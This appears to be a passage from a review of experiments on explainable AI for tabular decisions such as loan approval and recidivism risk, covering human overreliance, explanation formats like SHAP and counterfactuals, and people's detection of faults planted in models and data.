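Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right, w the share of wrong predictions that people overrule, and r the share of right predictions that they overrule. In this notation, overreliance is 1 − w and underreliance is r. If there are only two possible answers, people's accuracy differs from the model's by

(1 − p) × w − p × r

People therefore do better than the model only if w / r is greater than p / (1 − p). When the model is right 83% of the time, they have to be almost five times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a right one. When it is right 62.5% of the time, 1.7 times is enough. An explanation that makes people more likely to overrule right and wrong predictions by the same amount lowers their accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time.

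### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Their standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that judges whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people must either trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. The check can only confirm that there is an exit, because a faulty path doesn't prove that there is none. A small change to the question can remove the benefit. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to its chosen exit would not help, while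 the shortest paths to all three would.

An explanation that people can check can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people recognize every right answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time on their own would be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time with it.

A loan application has nothing like the maze's walls for an officer to check a prediction against. An attribution shows that debt counted against the applicant, and an officer who agrees that debt is bad will feel reassured whether or not the rejection is right. Fok and Weld give two reasons why looking for flaws in the model's reasoning seldom works either. A model can be wrong for a believable reason, so the explanation of a wrong prediction can look just like the explanation of a right one. It can also be right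 for a bad reason, so people who reject the reasoning may reject a right answer. Even people who avoid this mistake must still solve the problem from scratch. Chance also limits how reliably anyone can spot a wrong prediction, because two applicants with identical forms can have different outcomes.

One review of earlier experiments on 29 decision tasks attributed complementary performance to explanations only in tasks involving mazes and question answering. It did not do so for any of the tabular tasks, which included loans, income, recidivism and house prices.

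Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They pooled 11 comparisons between people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and people who saw the prediction alone. Explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Compared with having no AI, explained predictions raised accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations, so most of the benefit came from the prediction. Results varied widely, and Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect of adding an explanation in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The largest improvement came from van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment, and the largest decline from an experiment with Anchors rules.

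#### Objections to the argument

Some explanations of tabular predictions could still help people even if the average effect is near zero. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a bad prediction without establishing the right answer. For example, a doctor should doubt an AI's lung cancer diagnosis if it is based on a mark outside the lung. They also discuss a 2023 framework by Chen and colleagues, in which people use their intuitions about a task to spot signs of model error or learn something new from the model. In a prostate scan, those intuitions include where the prostate is and that dark areas suggest a tumor. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom improves decisions in practice.

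The theory is also hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance which explanations allow a check. Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, so they could attribute any improvement to the explanation making checking slightly easier. The maze with three exits is a better test because they predict the result beforehand.

Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. A bank may have to keep a person in charge of loan decisions even when the model is more accurate. An explanation that reduces overreliance would then help the bank, even if its officers remain less accurate than the model.

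#### What counts as a wrong prediction

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. Suppose two applicants submit identical forms, the model predicts that both will repay, and one defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who accepted both predictions relied on the model appropriately once and inappropriately once, although the officer had the same information both times. Fok and Weld would instead judge the officer's strategy, and call reliance appropriate when the model is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knows.

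An individual mistake can therefore be unavoidable, so no explanation should be expected to eliminate overreliance on tabular predictions. The usual measure of overreliance is still useful for comparing explanation formats, because randomly assigned groups face the same unavoidable mistakes if they all see the same cases.

### Four formats for the same loan requests

Cau and Spano divided their 288 participants evenly among six conditions. One group saw only the loan request. The second also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%. Each of the other four saw all of this plus either three neighbors, a SHAP chart, an Anchors rule or three DiCE counterfactuals. Everyone practiced on eight requests and learned the right answer after each one. They then decided on eight more without feedback and earned £0.12 for each right decision.

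The AI was wrong about three of the eight requests in each session, an accuracy of 62.5%. Cau and Spano deliberately raised the share of mistakes to study overreliance and did not tell participants. The appendix of their preprint gives the percentage of people who agreed with the AI on each scored request. These percentages are consistent with a total of 240 people, the number in the five groups that saw the AI's predictions.

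| AI's prediction | AI's confidence | Was the AI right? | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | High | Yes | 90.4% |
| Reject | High | Yes | 85.4% |
| Accept | Low | Yes | 71.2% |
| Accept | Low | Yes | 56.2% |
| Reject | Low | Yes | 44.2% |
| Accept | High | No | 85.4% |
| Reject | High | No | 72.9% |
| Accept | Low | No | 72.1% |

On average, people agreed with 69.5% of the AI's right predictions and 76.8% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 52.1%, while copying the AI every time would have given them 62.5%. Most of the times they overruled the AI, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

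The confidence score probably contributed. High confidence multiplied the odds that people agreed with the AI by about 3.4, but in the scored session the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence requests and three of the four low-confidence ones. Cau and Spano converted the model's uncertainty to a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the low scores ranged from 9% to 43%. Someone who reads "9%" as the chance that a yes-or-no prediction is right should do the opposite of what the AI recommends. Cau and Spano acknowledge the poor calibration as a limitation.

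People also ranked what mattered most to their decisions. When the AI's confidence was high, they ranked the explanation last, behind the loan details and the AI information. When it was low, they ranked the explanation and the AI information about equally. Two of the three wrong predictions came with high confidence, so people may have given the explanations the least weight in cases where they especially needed help spotting an error.

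#### The main result

Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions. They set the significance threshold at .01 because they were testing five hypotheses with models of this kind. The effects of SHAP (p = .035) and counterfactuals (p = .015) did not meet it, and the other two formats showed no sign of improving accuracy. Pairwise comparisons found no significant differences either. The abstract nevertheless says that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy.

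Cau and Spano's estimates for the two formats are nearly the same. SHAP raised the log-odds of a right answer (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.34 and counterfactuals raised them by 0.39, each with a standard error of 0.16. For someone who would otherwise be right 50% of the time, this means about 58% with SHAP and 60% with counterfactuals. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of that size, because with this standard error and threshold it had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the format raised accuracy from 50% to about 63%.

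#### Where the counterfactual gain came from

In a later, exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano looked separately at right and wrong predictions. They conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow right predictions, but also that counterfactuals can sometimes confuse people when the AI is right. These conclusions contradict each other, because when there are only two options, following a right prediction is the same as deciding correctly.

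The confusion comes from their interaction coefficients, which measure how much a format's effect on right predictions differs from its effect on wrong ones. In the accuracy analysis, the coefficient for counterfactuals is +0.87 (p = .0015), and the coefficient for their interaction with right predictions is −0.84 (p = .013). If +0.87 is the effect on wrong predictions, the effect on right ones is 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03, which is close to zero.

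Cau and Spano don't state that +0.87 applies to wrong predictions, but their analysis of reliance confirms it. People who judge wrong predictions more accurately agree with the AI less often, so the effect on agreement should be −0.87 for wrong predictions and +0.03 for right ones. The difference is +0.90, close to the reported interaction of +0.98 (p = .005). If +0.87 had been the effect on right predictions, the same calculation would give −0.90. Counterfactuals therefore helped people reject wrong predictions and made little difference to how often they accepted right ones.

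The effect is fairly large. If people would otherwise overrule 20% of wrong predictions, a coefficient of +0.87 raises this to about 37%. That would add 6.5 percentage points to overall accuracy in an experiment where three of eight predictions are wrong, but only about 3 for a bank whose model is wrong 17% of the time.

The result is best treated as a lead for further research. Cau and Spano had not planned this analysis, and they tested many combinations of formats, outcomes and types of case. Everyone saw the same three wrong predictions, and the statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between loan requests, so it can't show whether counterfactuals would help as much with other mistakes. Cau and Spano also don't say whether the coefficients compare counterfactuals with no AI or with an unexplained prediction. The effect on right predictions is uncertain too, with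 a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the share of right predictions that people accept could have fallen from 70% to about 62% or risen to about 78%.

#### Why counterfactuals but not neighbors

The counterfactuals and the neighbors looked almost identical on screen, each shown as three rows of loan details with the differences highlighted, yet the neighbors had no measurable effect. This may be because every counterfactual has the opposite outcome. An officer who sees a rejected applicant next to three near-copies that the model would approve has to consider whether approval might be right. In our loan example, two of the three neighbors were rejected, so they mostly support the model's decision.

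People rated the counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP charts (p = .015). They also rated the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy harder to understand when counterfactuals appeared beside them. Cau and Spano cite a 2025 study by Chae and colleagues with a similar pattern, in which counterfactuals improved performance but lowered satisfaction and understandability. Here again, ratings would be a poor guide to which format helps people most.

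Cau and Spano also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't were about equally accurate when they had explanations (p = .78).

### Counterfactuals and attributions for recidivism scores

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) tested the same two methods, SHAP and DiCE, on a different decision. They asked 559 people to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10, the chance that a defendant would commit another crime before trial. Each person judged 30 defendants under one of six conditions. One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another saw the profile and the model's risk score but no explanation.

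The other four groups also saw an explanation. One saw SHAP's full lists of the features that raised and lowered the risk, in order of importance, and another saw only the top feature from each list. A third saw three varied counterfactuals, in which any of the model's six features could change. The last saw three selective counterfactuals, in which only age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge could change. The counterfactuals showed changes that would move a score from above 5 to 5 or lower, or the reverse.

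Ibrahim and colleagues scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. An estimate of 7 out of 10 for someone who reoffended scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The model's average score was 0.80. The last column shows how much of the gap in score between unaided people and the model each group closed.

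| What people saw | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score, no explanation | 0.76 | 56% |
| Full SHAP lists | 0.76 | 54% |
| Top SHAP features | 0.75 | 47% |
| Varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |

People scored slightly lower with each of the four explanations than with none. The scores were also low, since someone who answered 5 for every defendant would be off by 0.5 each time and score 0.75. People given explanations were therefore about as accurate as if they had ignored the defendants, and the model was only moderately better.

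When the model was wrong, however, giving a high score to someone who did not reoffend or a low score to someone who did, only the varied counterfactuals significantly improved people's estimates compared with the unexplained score (p < .05). People who saw them were also the only group whose ratings of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced.

Over all cases, people did slightly worse on average with the varied counterfactuals than with the score alone. If the counterfactuals did help when the model was wrong, people must have done somewhat worse with them when it was right. Counterfactuals may therefore have made people doubt the model in general, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

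One participant's comment suggests a more selective use of counterfactuals. This person usually lowered their estimate when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. This is sensible, because a prediction is a close call if a small change would reverse it. Others found the counterfactuals too different from the defendant to be useful, with unrelated crimes or large differences in age. A bank that wants officers to judge whether a prediction was a close call should show them the smallest changes that would reverse it, and software that looks for varied counterfactuals may not return these.

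A third possibility is that participants lowered scores because they expected bias, even if they couldn't tell which scores were wrong. The profiles included race and gender, which the model did not use, and some participants said they expected risk algorithms to be biased. Every group lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white defendants, by a difference of 0.59 with varied counterfactuals and 0.15 with the unexplained score. Such general markdowns would improve estimates for people the model had wrongly scored as high risk, but not for people it had wrongly scored as low risk. Ibrahim and colleagues combined both kinds of error in one analysis, so it remains hard to separate general markdowns from recognition of wrong scores.

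### Neighbors that agree with a wrong model

Cau and Spano summarize two other 2023 experiments that included neighbors or other examples. In one, a team led by Chen (not the author of the intuition framework) compared attributions with examples in predicting people's incomes. Compared with no AI assistance, examples improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, attributions tended to increase overreliance.

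The other experiment, by Cau and colleagues, compared attributions, examples and rules in stock trading. When the AI was wrong but highly confident, people followed it more often with examples than with attributions or rules.

A likely reason is that a model tends to be confident where similar cases in its training data had the same outcome, and a neighbor search returns cases from the same area of the data. For the applicant from the previous section who scored −1.50, the closest past applicants would almost certainly all be rejections. If this applicant would have repaid, the officer would see a confident rejection and three more rejections that seem to confirm it. But if the display shows the model's predictions for the neighbors, as Cau and Spano's did, all the apparent confirmation comes from the model being checked.

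Our original applicant, who scored −0.30, has one approved neighbor, which gives the officer some reason to hesitate. Showing neighbors may therefore help when the prediction is a close call but do harm when the model is confidently wrong.

### Overreliance and underreliance across the four experiments

| Experiment | Decision | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cau and Spano | Loans | Lower with counterfactuals, in an exploratory analysis | No clear change with counterfactuals |
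| Chen and colleagues | Income | Tended to be higher with attributions | Examples improved accuracy when the AI was right, compared with no AI |
| Cau and colleagues | Stocks | Highest with examples when a wrong AI was confident | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Recidivism | Better estimates with varied counterfactuals when the score was wrong | Possibly higher with varied counterfactuals |

Counterfactuals helped people resist wrong predictions in both experiments that tested them. People did no worse on right predictions in the loan experiment, but the recidivism averages imply that they did worse there. This may be because the two experiments allowed different answers. Loan participants had to accept or reject, so a little more doubt about a right prediction often left their decision unchanged. Recidivism participants could move their estimate by one point out of ten, so even slight doubt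 lowered their score.

The experiments conflict more seriously about attributions and examples. Attributions looked riskier than examples for income predictions, but the reverse was true for stocks. The loan experiment found no reliable difference between them, although it used the income experiment's design for neighbors. The model's confidence could explain part of the conflict. The stock result concerns wrong predictions made with high confidence, where the neighbors tend to share the same label. An experiment with more low-confidence mistakes would show people more neighbors whose labels differ from the model's prediction.

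The gain from examples in the income experiment was measured against having no AI, so it may have come from the AI's answer rather than the examples. The studies also displayed feature attributions differently. Cau and Spano's SHAP chart used bar length to show the size of each contribution, while Ibrahim and colleagues listed features in order of importance. Wang and Yin's results on calibrated trust, described earlier, changed with the task, so the same chart could help more on loans than on forests.

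None of the four studies shows whether these formats would work for experienced loan officers. Cau and Spano (2025) compared attributions for single cases with explanations of the whole model in a follow-up on loan approval and hiring, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*. They conclude that the benefit depends on whether the model is right, the user's traits and the context.

### Giving loan officers something to check

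The bank can make neighbors more useful by showing whether those past borrowers repaid instead of what the model predicted for them. Repayment records don't describe the model, but they are evidence of what happened, so they can contradict its predictions. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, it matters more that people can verify the answer than that the explanation faithfully describes the model.

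Three similar past borrowers are too few to show reliably whether a prediction is wrong. Suppose the model approves an applicant because it estimates that 10% of similar borrowers default, but the true rate is 40%. Among three such borrowers, at least one will have defaulted 78% of the time if the model is wrong, but also 27% of the time if it is right. Among 20, at least five will have defaulted about 95% of the time if the model is wrong and 4% of the time if it is right. Reading 20 rows of loan details is tedious, but an officer can easily read "5 of the 20 most similar borrowers defaulted".

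The best records for this are loans that ended after the bank trained the model. A well-built model has already learned from older loans, so they will seldom contradict its predictions. The bank would also have to make sure that the borrowers are similar, because 20 neighbors span a wider range of incomes and debts than three.

This check works only for approvals. The bank has no repayment record for people it turned down, so an officer who suspects that our applicant's rejection is wrong has few similar borrowers to look at. The bank could collect these records by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model narrowly rejects and accepting some additional defaults. Until then, a wrongly rejected applicant depends mostly on an officer who knows something that isn't on the form, such as the car loan the applicant paid off last week.

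## Helping people find a fault in the model itself

A loan officer who learns about the paid-off car loan can correct one decision. But if a programmer has reversed the sign of the weight on years in the job, so that every extra year lowers an applicant's score by 0.10, overruling the model on one application leaves the mistake in place for everyone else. Somebody has to notice that the model itself is wrong, and a developer or an auditor is more likely to do so than a loan officer.

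With the fault, our applicant scores −0.20 − 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.60 = +0.10, and the bank approves. The approval doesn't look suspicious, because the applicant was close to the cutoff and may well repay. If the four features are independent and roughly normally distributed, the faulty model and the correct one make the same decision for about 79% of applicants. Someone who reviews decisions one by one will therefore mostly see sensible ones. An occasional odd decision is weak evidence of a fault, because a sound model also makes wrong predictions.

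The explanations differ in how much of the fault they reveal.

| Explanation | What a reader sees for our applicant |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Three years in the job adds 0.20 |
| Counterfactuals | The bank would refuse with a debt ratio of 43, an income of 42, or five years in the job |
| Rule | The bank approves anyone with an income of at least 45, a debt ratio of at most 40, at most four years in the job and no late payments |
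| Neighbors | The bank approved (47, 38, 3, 0) and (46, 36, 4, 0) but refused (44, 41, 4, 0) |
| Importance | Late payments 0.60, debt ratio 0.50, income 0.40, years in job 0.30 |

The counterfactual with five years in the job is the clearest sign of a fault, because no bank means to refuse people for staying longer in a job. Software that returns only the nearest counterfactual wouldn't show it, because raising the debt ratio to 43 is a change of 0.3 standard deviations, while two more years in the job is a change of 0.67.

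The attribution reveals the fault only to a reader who knows that three years is below average. A reader who takes a plus sign to mean that the feature helps applicants will see nothing wrong with +0.20 next to "years in job", and would find the correct model's −0.20 more puzzling.

The rule contains an odd condition, "at most four years in the job", but rules for other applicants may omit it. The faulty model approves anyone with an income of 80, a debt ratio of 10, no late payments and up to 33 years in the job, so a rule for such a person would hardly need a condition on years.

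The fault is hard to see from the neighbors. The refused neighbor scores 0.19 less than our applicant, and 0.10 of that comes from the extra year. But this neighbor also has a higher debt ratio and a lower income, so a reader already has a good explanation for the refusal. Feature importance doesn't show the fault at all, because it ignores the sign of the weights and gives the same four numbers for both models.

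### Which way a feature pushes

To spot a reversed sign, people must read the direction of an effect from the explanation. Chen and colleagues, whose SimEvals method trains an algorithm in the reader's place, also tested whether 80 crowd workers could do this. For each question, people saw a prediction from a model with two features and decided whether raising one of them would raise the output. The model changed with each question, so nobody could learn a fixed answer. People answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 without.

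One group saw LIME weights, another saw SHAP values, and a third saw contributions from a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up one curve per feature, so its attributions come from the model itself. The loan model is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. The LIME group was right 69.4% of the time, significantly more often than the SHAP group (41.4%), the GAM group (45.7%) or a group without explanations (48.6%).

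LIME's weight approximates the slope, so its sign shows whether the model's prediction rises or falls as a feature increases. For the faulty loan model, LIME would print −0.10 next to years in the job for every applicant, and a reader wouldn't need to know the average to interpret it. People had to work this out from the feedback to benefit, and scores in the LIME group varied widely. Chen and colleagues attributed this variation to some participants never learning how to use the weights.

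### Faults that came in with the data

Many faults begin in the training data. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about the problems they run into at work, then built those problems into census-style income records. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company the data, a trained model and an explanation tool. Six got a GAM, and five got a model made of many decision trees, with SHAP charts. Four of the problems were defects in particular features.

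| Planted defect | Noticed by (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One type of government employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Weekly hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 |

That makes 11 successes out of a possible 44, even though the questions pointed to the affected feature and any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as a success. More people dealt with the other two problems, which relied less on reading the charts. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognized that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve a model.

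The participants were fairly confident that they understood the charts, rating their understanding at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The fault was visible in the chart, but this participant accepted it as a fact about income. Because nobody worked without a tool, the experiment can't show whether SHAP or the GAM helped people find faults.

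Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Some of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the features that mattered least appeared to matter most. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but not their confidence in the explanations. Few people in any group voiced suspicions. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use, and the rearrangement did not significantly affect those ratings.

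People who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and the rearranged charts lowered their confidence in the model more. The two tools explained different models, though, so some of the difference could come from one model's curves being easier to read. In an exploratory analysis, people with more machine learning experience gave lower readiness ratings.

#### One explanation or a thousand

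Chen and colleagues had an algorithm judge whether a model's training data contained the age defect. They trained many models on different samples of the income records and planted the defect in about half of the samples. The algorithm judged each model from a set of its predictions, with or without explanations. Eighty crowd workers, 20 per group, later did the same task using scatter plots of the explanations for 1,000 predictions.

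| | Algorithm, 1 prediction | Algorithm, 10 | Algorithm, 100 | Algorithm, 1,000 | People, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

With a single SHAP explanation, the algorithm did only somewhat better than guessing. The fault is a spike in the contribution of age at exactly 38, which is visible only when compared with the contributions at nearby ages. An auditor who opens one explanation at a time could go through dozens without seeing it. The reversed sign in the loan model is different, because someone who knows which sign to expect can see it in a single attribution.

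People with SHAP or GAM charts did about equally well (p = 0.998), and significantly better than people with LIME or with predictions only. They still gave the wrong verdict about a third of the time on a fault that the algorithm never missed, even after 15 practice questions about it. People with predictions only did worse than chance, by more than their group's margin of error of ±5.2 points. Something in the plots may have misled them, so this group is a poor baseline. People with SHAP scored 27 points higher than this group, but 17 points higher than they would have by guessing.

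The fault is also easier to find when more of the data is corrupted. Kaur and colleagues describe corrupting the ages of 10% of high earners, but when Chen and colleagues rebuilt the data, a rate of 30% produced charts much closer to the published ones. At 10%, the algorithm's average accuracy with 1,000 predictions was 82.3% with SHAP and 75.2% with the GAM, and it varied a great deal between runs. At 20%, it was 100% with both. If the true rate was 30%, the fault that the seven data scientists missed was fairly obvious.

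Chen and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the education defect, where two features carry the same information. With SHAP, its accuracy rose from 74.7% when 10% of the records had matching values to 99.7% when 90% did. With LIME, it stayed between 54% and 58%, and the GAM results were too erratic to interpret.

LIME was therefore the best of the tested attributions for finding the direction of an effect but the worst for finding these data defects. It probably missed the defects because its weight for age summarizes a neighborhood of ages, which smooths away a spike at one age.

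These experiments included no counterfactuals, rules or neighbors. Counterfactuals might reveal the age defect, for example if they repeatedly showed that the model would have classified the person as a high earner at exactly 38. A reader would need to see several to notice the repetition.

### A weight on race

Some faults change only a few decisions. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained a logistic regression on five features, including race, to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The records had a known racial bias. The researchers trained a second version after using software to reduce the bias in the records, and the weight on being African American changed from 0.177 to −0.036. Accuracy was 67.1% before and 67.6% after, so checking it would not have revealed the bias.

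The experiment divided 160 crowd workers among eight groups, one for each combination of the two models and four styles of explanation:

| Style | What people saw | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Each feature's weight, drawn as a row of plus or minus signs | Whole model |
| Demographic | For each category, the share of past defendants with the predicted outcome | Whole model |
| Sensitivity | Changes to single features that would reverse the prediction | One case |
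| Case-based | The share of past defendants with identical features who had the predicted outcome | One case |

The sensitivity style is a counterfactual explanation, and the case-based style shows neighbors as a percentage. The influence style is like the importance column in the loan example, but with plus and minus signs.

Each person judged six defendants. For each one, they first made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly. Two of the six came from a small set of defendants for whom changing race alone would have reversed the biased model's prediction.

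People gave lower ratings to the biased model (p = 0.03) and to the cases where race changed the prediction (p < 0.001). Sensitivity explanations produced the widest gap in ratings between those cases and the others, significantly wider than influence explanations did (p = 0.02). Case-based explanations also tended to produce a wider gap than influence explanations (p = 0.07). The gap was probably widest with sensitivity explanations because people could read in them directly that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been white, while influence explanations showed race as one fairly small weight among several.

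Dodge and colleagues name no explanation style as the best at exposing bias in the model as a whole. Explanations of the whole model even raised perceived fairness among people who already trusted machine learning. About a third of participants considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair. The advantage of sensitivity explanations on cases decided by race appeared only among people who thought using race was unfair.

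Dodge and colleagues measured fairness judgments, not fault detection. Participants did not have to say whether the model was biased or which feature was responsible. A person can notice the role of race and approve of it, or give a low rating for an unrelated reason. Case-based explanations tended to get lower fairness ratings overall (p = 0.06 compared with influence explanations), and comments suggest that people thought there were too few identical defendants, or too narrow a majority among them, to justify a prediction.

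The experiment also made the bias much easier to find than it would be in practice. Race decided the prediction for 23 defendants and not for the other 992. Someone who read counterfactuals for six defendants picked at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing one of the 23, and would need to read about 130 for a 95% chance. For an auditor who can read only a few explanations, a list of weights is more dependable because it always includes race. An auditor who uses counterfactuals should have the software select cases near the decision boundary, or change the race in every record and count how many predictions flip.

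### Starting from the largest errors

Developers can also work backward from bad predictions. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, did this with the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize, whose analysts wanted to forecast monthly store sales with a more complex model. The model used 45 features, and about 4% of its forecasts had large errors, meaning errors more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the third quartile, a common definition of an outlier.

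For each large error, their software takes the five features that LIME ranks highest. It changes one feature at a time, 10,000 times each, to a random value from the range that is normal among well-predicted stores. It keeps the altered records whose new forecast is close enough to the actual sales. The feature's "reasonable range" is its average value in these records, plus or minus one standard deviation. In one example, a store had spent 18,161 on advertising, and the reasonable range was 8,290 to 15,322. The display also gives a trend for each feature, such as "as input increases, sales increase".

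The trend could expose the reversed sign in the loan model, because the line for years in the job would read "as input increases, the score decreases". The ranges are weaker evidence of a fault. If a fire closed a store for two weeks, the forecast would be far too high, and the software would produce lower ranges for advertising and staff hours even though the model had no fault.

Unusual values are also a poor warning sign by themselves. All five features lay outside their ranges for 48% of forecasts with large errors and 24% of the others. Since only 4% of forecasts have large errors, a forecast with all five values out of range has about a 1 in 13 chance of having a large error.

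Lucic and colleagues tested the explanations on 44 company employees and members of the University of Amsterdam. Participants saw a store's values and the explanation and had to judge whether the forecast would have a large error. On each of two such questions, 84.1% were right. In a third question, they saw a forecast with a large error and had to say how to change the inputs to get a reasonable one, which 75.0% did correctly.

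The 31 people in the comparison group did not answer these questions. They saw the values and whether the error was large, and were asked only whether they had enough information to explain it. In trial runs, people without explanations had found the questions confusing. The only baseline for the average score of 81.1% is therefore guessing, which would give about 50% on the first two questions. People can also answer those two by checking whether each value lies inside its printed range, which tests their ability to read the table.

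On the attitude questions, people who saw explanations agreed more than the comparison group that they understood why the model made large errors, but they were no more willing to trust the model or support its use. Lucic and colleagues recruited the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random, though the groups' initial attitudes did not differ significantly.

The researchers planned to give the comparison group LIME explanations, but dropped the idea because testers couldn't use them to answer questions about errors. LIME picked nearly the same features whether the forecast was good or bad. For instance, advertising costs made up 18.8% of its top-five features for forecasts with large errors and 18.7% for the rest.

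### The experiment that is missing

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that compare explanation formats on planted faults in tabular models. The closest recent work is about the people who use the tools. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists and found that curiosity drives the novices, while efficiency and caution drive the experts.

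A suitable experiment could use several versions of a loan model, half of them sound and half with one fault each: a reversed sign, a spike at a single value, or a small weight on a feature that the bank's policy forbids. Everyone would first read the policy, which would state the direction in which each permitted feature should count. Without this step, the test would partly measure what people already know about lending.

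Participants would see 12 applications per model, with the model's decisions and whether each borrower would have repaid. Every model, sound or faulty, would be wrong about two of the 12, so a wrong prediction alone would not reveal a fault. Four groups would each get one type of explanation for these applications (attributions, counterfactuals, rules or neighbors), and a control group would get no explanations. Another group could see a chart of SHAP values for 1,000 applications, since 12 explanations may be too few to reveal a spike.

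After each model, participants would answer whether it has a fault that affects many applicants and, if so, which feature is involved and what is wrong with it. The main measure would be the share of correct verdicts. The experimenter should report results for faulty and sound models separately, because some formats may just make people more suspicious. If people with one format flag 70% of the faulty models and 50% of the sound ones, 60% of their verdicts are correct. If people with another flag 55% and 25%, they find fewer faults but get 65% right. A larger share of their alarms are also correct, which helps a developer who has to investigate each one. A second measure would be whether participants name the right feature, to separate those who found the fault from those who guessed.

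If each person judges six models, three of them sound, an experiment would need about 60 people in each of the five main groups, or 300 in all, to detect an improvement from 50% correct in the control group to 65%. This assumes a correction for four comparisons, 80% power and an intraclass correlation of 0.1. Testing whether a format produces the same improvement for one particular fault would take about 240 people per group, because each person sees each fault only once. The larger study seems the better one to run, since in the LIME and SHAP results the best attribution for one fault was the worst for another.
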